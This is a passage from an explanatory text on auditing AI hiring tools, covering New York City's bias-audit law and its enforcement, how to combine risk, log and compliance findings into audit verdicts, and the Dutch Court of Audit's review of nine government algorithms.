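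*Missing data* was a bigger problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several it was unknown for far more applicants than it was known. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated limits for each group's selection rate:

selected ÷ (applicants + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

Here "selected" and "applicants" count only people known to belong to the group. Both limits assume that all the unknown applicants belong to the group. The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit assumes that the tool selected them all. For women in the invented audit, the limits are 168/600 and 368/600, or 28 and 61 per cent. With the men's rate held at 50 per cent, the women's ratio could be anywhere from 0.56 to 1.23.

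This range is wider than 0.69 to 0.84 because the formula does not use the number of unknown applicants the tool selected (40), which the city does not require employers to publish. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report selection rates for people of unknown sex or race, which would let readers calculate a narrower range.

Gerchick and colleagues applied the formula to the published audits and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That figure assumes that all the missing applicants belong to one group, which they accept is unlikely. When the missing applicants were assumed to have the same mix of sex and race as the others, the share fell to 28 per cent. Neither figure measures how many tools actually had a ratio that low, but a published ratio of 0.84 or 0.9 is much less reassuring when it leaves out many applicants.

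### Pooled data, test data and the median

About three-quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning results from real applicants. The law lets several employers pool their data and share one audit of the same tool. An employer that already uses the tool must contribute data, but readers often can't tell how much of the total that employer supplied.

Suppose a large employer selects 900 of 1,800 men and 900 of 1,800 women, while a small one selects 100 of 200 men and 50 of 200 women. The pooled ratio for women is 0.95, but the ratio at the small employer is 0.50. Both employers could publish the pooled ratio, and a woman applying to the small one could not tell that the tool selected women there at half the rate of men.

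Pooling may also explain why reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to share results for tools made by HireVue, a hiring software company. Sharing results may be legal, but anyone who counted the reports as separate evidence would be counting the same analysis several times.

Another 16 per cent of the reports used test data, which the law allows only when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. The tool did not produce these scores, so they cannot show how it treats people. The researchers could not identify the type of data used in the remaining 9 per cent.

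Comparing scores at the median can miss a gap even when the data is complete. Suppose the invented tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 500 of each score above the median. The official ratio is 1.00. But recruiters read only the top tenth, and if that contains 130 men and 70 women, the ratio at that cut-off is 0.54. Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to report differences across the whole range of scores. An auditor can do this voluntarily. For this tool, the auditor should at least repeat the calculation at the cut-off each employer uses.

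The law sets no pass mark, so some auditors set their own. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" various standards even when sex or race was unknown for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by this auditor that recorded any failure.

### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rule defines this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same software, and only one would need an audit.

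For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) asked 155 students to act as job seekers and check the websites of 391 employers for evidence of compliance. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers explain why nobody can conclude from this that the employers without a report, about 95 per cent, were breaking the law.

An employer may have no published audit because it does not use an automated hiring tool, does not know about the law, or has decided that its tool is outside the definition. It may also still be looking for an auditor, or have chosen not to publish a bad result. In other cases, the report may exist but the students did not find it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer had to publish one. Researchers therefore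 cannot calculate how many employers are breaking the law, although they can count those that demonstrably comply.

Employers have a financial reason not to publish their audits. Wright and colleagues put the largest possible fine at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost much more, and publishing a low ratio might help someone bring such a case. The published audits may therefore give too favourable a picture of the tools in use. According to Gerchick and colleagues, 96 per cent of the 386 ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.8.

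That figure can be consistent with the 53 per cent of audits that had a ratio below 0.8, because an audit can contain 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for combinations. If each had an independent 4 per cent chance of being below 0.8, about 61 per cent of audits would contain at least one. A summary of all the ratios can therefore look much better than a summary of the audits, even if the underlying results are similar.

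The hypothetical tool's log could help determine whether the law applies. Suppose an employer claims that its recruiters give the ranking no more weight than an applicant's references. If the log shows that the recruiters opened only the top 40 of 400 applications, the ranking alone excluded the other 360. But job seekers cannot see the log, so someone with the power to demand it would have to request it.

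### The state's audit of the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published Audit Report 2024-N-6 (cited in Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*), which reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. It concluded that the department had not set up an effective enforcement system.

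The department relied mainly on complaints. It received only two, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). The state's auditors made test calls to 311, the city's information line, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Even a working complaints line would uncover few violations, because applicants seldom know that an audit is missing.

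The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits, and found one problem. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, write that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and publication. They work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and conducted the ones in about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied.

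The gap shows how much the result of a compliance check depends on the reviewer's procedure. DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help. The 17 are possible violations, and several could concern the same company, so they do not show that half of the 32 companies broke the law.

All 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, so neither review covered employers that had published no audit. The most serious violation, using a tool that had never been audited, would be found among those employers.

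In June 2025, the department's commissioner at the time had warned the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). In response to the state's audit, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but it accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, review bias audits more closely and provide more technical help. Timko and Schmidt report that it refused to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process to look for violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations that the state had found.

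Those refusals leave the largest gap open. Wright and colleagues had written that the law does not let the department investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, the state's auditors believed the department could do so but rarely did. If the auditors are right, the department needs no new law to start asking employers which hiring tools they use.

### Enforcement in 2026

The city has not changed the rule. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* still shows the version that took effect on 5 July 2023. *Local Law 25 of 2026* (City of New York, 2026) requires a study of how these tools affect the city's own employees but adds no duties for other employers.

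The department has changed more. Sam Levine, who led consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, took over in January 2026. According to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), its early actions concerned issues such as hidden fees, subscriptions and delivery workers' pay. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) described a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and an interest in algorithmic decisions. It advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. In August, however, Cunningham and Witt had treated stricter enforcement of the hiring law as only a possibility.

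*NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), a bill before the New York City Council, would create an office for complaints about AI. The office would have to run an online complaints portal, recommend enforcement and issue public warnings. It would respond to complaints about violations of consumer protection law, so it might still miss employers whose applicants have no reason to complain.

### The case for the law

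Supporters of the law can point out that almost every criticism above depends on figures it made public. If the reports had stayed private, outsiders could not have discovered that an auditor had used random numbers, or that applicants were missing from most calculations. Gerchick and colleagues have published their dataset and code, so other researchers can compare tools, auditors and years using a common measure. These comparisons are rough, because employers pool data and auditors apply the definitions differently, but no comparable public collection existed before 2023. Wright and colleagues also credit the law with creating a market for auditors.

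The law's fixed formula comes close to the binary rules that Falco and colleagues wanted. An employer can also compare the result with last year's and investigate any drop, though the law does not require it to act.

Illinois and Connecticut have taken other approaches. Cunningham and Witt describe an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that forbids employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. A Connecticut law that starts in October 2027 requires notices to applicants but no bias audit, though courts may consider an employer's own tests for bias. Applicants have clearer protection against biased tools in Illinois but are more likely to find published figures about them in New York City, and a law could provide both.

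It is hard to say whether the New York law has made hiring fairer. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some employers avoided the tools even without enforcement. Avoiding them could protect applicants from a biased tool, but it could also return them to biased recruiters, whose selection rates the law doesn't require employers to publish.

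Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register a compliant audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and that the agency publish all audits in one place and keep the old ones. These steps would make missing yearly updates easy to spot, but they would not by themselves end null compliance, because an employer could still decide that its tool needs no audit. The city could close that gap by requiring every employer that scores or ranks applicants with software to register the tool, and to explain why if it considers the tool exempt.

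## Combining the three parts into one audit verdict

An employer can meet every requirement of New York City's hiring law even when the tool's log shows a large gap between men and women that the official calculation misses. An auditor therefore has to compare the findings on the risk assessment, the audit trail and legal compliance before reaching a verdict.

### Tracing a hazard through all three parts

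The auditor can start from a hazard in the provider's risk register and look for the matching safeguard, log event and legal duty. For the invented hiring tool, four such rows might be:

| Predicted hazard | Safeguard | Log event that would reveal failure | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model ranks qualified people with career gaps too low | The model does not see employment dates | A recruiter marks a low-ranked applicant with a gap as qualified | Reduce foreseeable risks (AI Act, Article 9) |
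| The filter rejects valid foreign licences | A recruiter reviews unrecognised licences | A second check finds that a rejected licence was valid | Reduce foreseeable risks (AI Act, Article 9) |
| Scanned CVs disappear before ranking | Failed conversions go to a recruiter | An application in the employer's records has no ranking | Record events and keep the logs (AI Act, Articles 12 and 19) |
| The tool selects too few women | The employer compares selection rates every month | The comparison finds a low ratio at the employer's cut-off | Publish a yearly bias audit (New York City's Local Law 144) |

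An empty cell shows the auditor where to look. If no log event could reveal that a safeguard had failed, nobody can check the provider's claim that it works. If recruiters keep overriding the tool for applicants with foreign degrees and the register lists no related hazard, the provider has probably missed one. An empty last cell is less serious, but the auditor should still keep the row, since ranking older applicants low harms them whether or not a law requires a comparison by age.

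Davis and colleagues note that aviation auditors test for a fault at the level where it arises, so a fault in the whole system needs a test of the whole system. In the first row, a test of the model might confirm that it never sees employment dates. The auditor would also have to check that the converted CV contains the applicant's full experience and that recruiters reread some low-ranked applications.

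### When the parts disagree

*A sound assessment can conflict with the log.* Suppose the provider tested release 3.2 on enough applications and reasonably accepted the career-gap risk. After release 3.3 replaces it, the share of applicants with long gaps who reach the top tenth falls from 9 to 4 per cent. The auditor first checks that the assessment and the log define a career gap in the same way. If they do, the log is better evidence of what happened, but the auditor should judge the assessment by what the provider could have known when writing it. The auditor can still reach a positive conclusion on the assessment of release 3.2, but reaches a negative one on the provider if it released version 3.3 without reassessing the risk or ignored the drop for months.

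*A lawful system can have a high residual risk.* In the earlier example, the women's impact ratio was 1.00 by New York's official calculation but 0.54 in the top tenth. The employer complies with New York's law once it has met the other requirements. The auditor should report the 0.54 as prominently as the 1.00, and can call it a failure if the provider or employer agreed to a limit beforehand. Without a limit, the auditor can only report the ratio, explain whom it affects and recommend seeking advice on discrimination law.

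*An employer can break a rule even when its AI system is low-risk.* Suppose an employer uses AI to suggest interview times and has taken no measures to support its staff's AI literacy, which Article 4 of the AI Act requires. A bad suggestion wastes a few minutes of someone's time. The auditor should still conclude that the employer has not complied with Article 4, because the duty has no exception for harmless tools, but should state in the report that the harm is small and a short course would probably fix the problem. Otherwise, a reader might think this employer is as careless as one that ignored the career-gap fault.

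### Deciding whether a fault is material

In financial auditing, an error is material if it could reasonably change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. An AI auditor can likewise ask whether an employer, a regulator or an applicant would act differently if they knew about a fault.

Whether a fault in the log is material depends only partly on its size. The 250 applications missing from the log in the earlier example were about 0.1 per cent of the total, but the 180 scans among them were 4.5 per cent of all scans, which matters to anyone who applied that way. A single altered entry can also be material if the engineer who changed it could have changed any other entry.

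*Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, by Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, describes how the Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits the Dutch central government, makes such judgements. The court's auditors first rate each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective, then rate the residual risk as low, medium or high. An ineffective control means a high risk unless the context or another measure reduces it. A missing check on the scheduling tool could therefore be a low risk, while the same omission in the hiring tool would probably remain a high one.

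### When logs are missing

If the provider has lost log entries that were under its control and less than six months old, it has breached the AI Act's minimum retention period, so the audit's conclusion on that duty is negative. For any other audit question, the verdict depends on whether the missing entries could change the answer.

For example, employers' records might show that 10,000 qualified applicants had a long career gap. If 20 per cent of qualified people without a gap reached the top tenth, the provider's limit of 3 points means that at least 17 per cent of those with a gap, or 1,700 people, should have done so too. The range in this table runs from none of the missing applicants reaching the top tenth to all of them reaching it:

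| Rankings missing | Known to have reached the top tenth | Possible share | Conclusion on the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,750 | 17.5% to 18.5% | Positive |
| 1,000 | 1,600 | 16% to 26% | Disclaimer |
| 1,000 | 600 | 6% to 16% | Negative |

In the second case, the auditor should look for copies of the missing entries held by employers or the model's supplier before disclaiming an opinion. The share among the 9,000 surviving rankings is 17.8 per cent, which would meet the limit if the losses were random. But a fault that deletes entries may well affect some applicants more than others.

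A provider with bad results might deliberately lose its logs to get a disclaimer instead of a negative opinion. The separate negative conclusion on record-keeping makes this less attractive. If the auditor finds that someone deliberately deleted entries, every record that person controlled is in doubt, and the auditor may have to disclaim an opinion on much more than the missing entries.

### Why an average hides failures

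Averaging the scores for the parts would let good paperwork make up for a broken safeguard. If a provider's register lists 95 per cent of hazards, its log would reveal 95 per cent of those, and staff act on 20 per cent of the warnings, the average is 70 per cent, but the provider deals with only 18 per cent of the hazards (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.20). A provider that scored 70 per cent at every step would have the same average but would deal with 34 per cent of the hazards.

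Separate conclusions avoid this problem and show each reader what needs repair, but they also let a provider advertise its best result and leave out the others. A single grade is harder to quote selectively, and it may be all that a small employer reads when choosing between two tools. However, if any breach makes the grade negative, as under the EU's platform rules, nearly all providers fail and the grade does little to distinguish between them.

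The best compromise is probably to publish both and let the worst material finding determine the overall grade. The sentence that gives the grade should also name that finding. Poretschkin and colleagues likewise assess each risk area separately, summarise the results for six dimensions such as fairness and reliability, and then assess the system across all six. That last step can catch trade-offs, for example if hiding employment dates made the hiring tool fairer but less accurate.

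### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) introduced a framework for auditing government algorithms. It covers governance, models and data, privacy, and IT controls such as access rights, with ethical questions in all four areas. The framework includes all three parts of an AI audit, since auditors ask whether an organisation reconsiders the algorithm's risks at set times, keeps logs of how the algorithm works, and meets its duties under the GDPR.

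In 2022, the court applied the framework to nine algorithms and published the full report as *Algoritmes getoetst* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022). An algorithm failed if its residual risk was high on any of the main elements, however well it did on the rest.

| Algorithm's task | Result | Main faults |
|---|---|---|
| Assess medical fitness to drive; match traffic fines to addresses; alert municipalities to possible errors in welfare payments | Met the requirements | None |
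| Assess claims for housing benefit, state pensions and Covid-19 business support | Did not | Weak IT controls |
| Check the quality of passport photos | Did not | No clear agreement with the supplier, no data protection assessment |
| Search for earlier registrations of migrants | Did not | Missing governance controls for outsourced work, no proof that IT controls worked |
| Forecast where and when crime is likely | Did not | No bias check, no data protection assessment, unnecessary data on nationality |

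The court chose algorithms that strongly affect people and seemed likely to have problems, so the failure rate does not apply to the whole government. It based its ratings on documents, interviews and what auditors observed during the interviews. At least two people rated each algorithm, and the organisations could respond before the ratings became final.

Six of the nine organisations did not know whether access to the algorithm and its data, and the ability to change them, were limited to the staff who needed it. Some also never compared an algorithm's inputs with its outputs. They assumed that it had processed everyone because there were no error messages. With the same assumption, an organisation would also miss the hiring tool's missing scans.

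A pass did not mean that an algorithm's results were accurate. Five months later, the government's answers to parliament, in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2022), showed that nobody had figures on how often the welfare alerts were correct. By contrast, the driver-testing agency regularly sampled its algorithm's decisions and found no faults. Good records of decisions also did not make up for a missing data protection assessment. The passport photo algorithm failed the audit even though, according to the same answers, linked systems kept each photo for 16 years, along with any official's reason for overruling the algorithm.

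### What happened after the verdict

The state secretary for digitisation asked information and privacy officers in the departments whether the organisations could responsibly keep using the six algorithms while they fixed the faults. The officers judged the risks sufficiently under control for the time being. Their judgment provided weaker assurance than the court's because they worked for the departments responsible for the algorithms.

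Some organisations disputed the findings. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying. The justice minister replied that the court had rated 23 of the police's measures fully effective, and that most of the others existed but lacked sufficient documentation. The ministry also questioned why a simple search for migrants' records counted as high-risk, but promised an impact analysis.

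The police had a point about documentation. An undocumented measure may still work, and a disclaimer might describe the evidence better than a failing mark. But 23 effective measures could not make up for the missing bias check. If officers had watched some neighbourhoods more closely in the past, the algorithm might send them back there. The government said the crime data came mainly from reports by the public, which makes this less likely, but only a check could show whether it happened.

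The court also warned that switching off an algorithm has drawbacks. The benefits agency stopped using a risk model in 2020 because the model did not comply with privacy law, and the data protection authority found its use of nationality discriminatory. Without it, the agency needed more people to check applications. An auditor who recommends withdrawing a system should therefore say what will replace it.

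Since 2022, the court has examined AI in its yearly audits of ministries. When an algorithm fails, the court also decides whether to give the minister a formal shortcoming or only a point to consider. Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, who work at the court, report that organisations documented their use of data much better after these audits. One organisation had a small team working through more than fifty data protection assessments.

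Audits of individual algorithms reach only a small part of the Dutch government's AI. According to Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested. About half had no proper risk assessment, and 5 per cent were in the public register. In May 2026, the court called for improvements to the algorithm that customs uses to check strategic goods passing through the country. It rated the export control policy as moderate, partly because nobody could tell how far the checks prevented misuse of those goods abroad.

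### What the report contains and who acts on it

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to use a standard structure, with sections for the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning and the recommendations. The company can correct factual errors before publication but should have no influence over the conclusions. Its board, its executives and in some cases regulators receive the full report, while the public may get a shortened version. The shortened version should still contain every conclusion and the reason for each disclaimer, because otherwise the company could remove the worst results by calling them confidential.

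For the hiring tool, the report should also name the release, the period and the legal interpretations used, and state which records the auditor could not obtain. Each recommendation needs a named person and a deadline. For example, the provider's head of machine learning might have two weeks to repair release 3.3. The recruitment manager at each employer would have to reread the applications that the faulty release ranked too low, because the repair doesn't help applicants recruiters have already rejected. The provider's board should confirm that both tasks are complete, and the auditor should check a sample.

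### When a conclusion expires

Parts of a system change at different speeds. Brundage and colleagues would examine slow-moving matters such as governance at regular intervals, start a new review after a major release or serious incident, and use software to watch settings that change daily. For the hiring tool, the report could list the changes that end each conclusion:

| Change | Conclusions that expire | Conclusions that can stand |
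|---|---|---|
| New language model or conversion program | Fairness of rankings, residual risks | Staff training |
| New logging software | Completeness of the log from that date | Completeness of earlier entries |
| Recruiters stop rereading low-ranked applications | Residual risk for people with career gaps | Tests of the model alone |
| Use for promotions or in another country | Legal compliance, risks to the people affected | Tests for the original use |
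| Amended law | Compliance with the amended duty | Findings about what the tool did |

A list like this is more useful than a clause saying the audit lapses after any "significant" change. Davis and colleagues point out that it is unclear when a company's modifications to someone else's AI system trigger duties under the AI Act, so the two sides could easily disagree about what the clause means.

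Software can compare the version number in each log entry with the one in the audit report and warn employers when they differ. This would miss updates that the model's supplier doesn't announce, so the provider should also run the same few hundred test applications through the tool every week and call the auditor back if the scores change by more than they normally do between runs.
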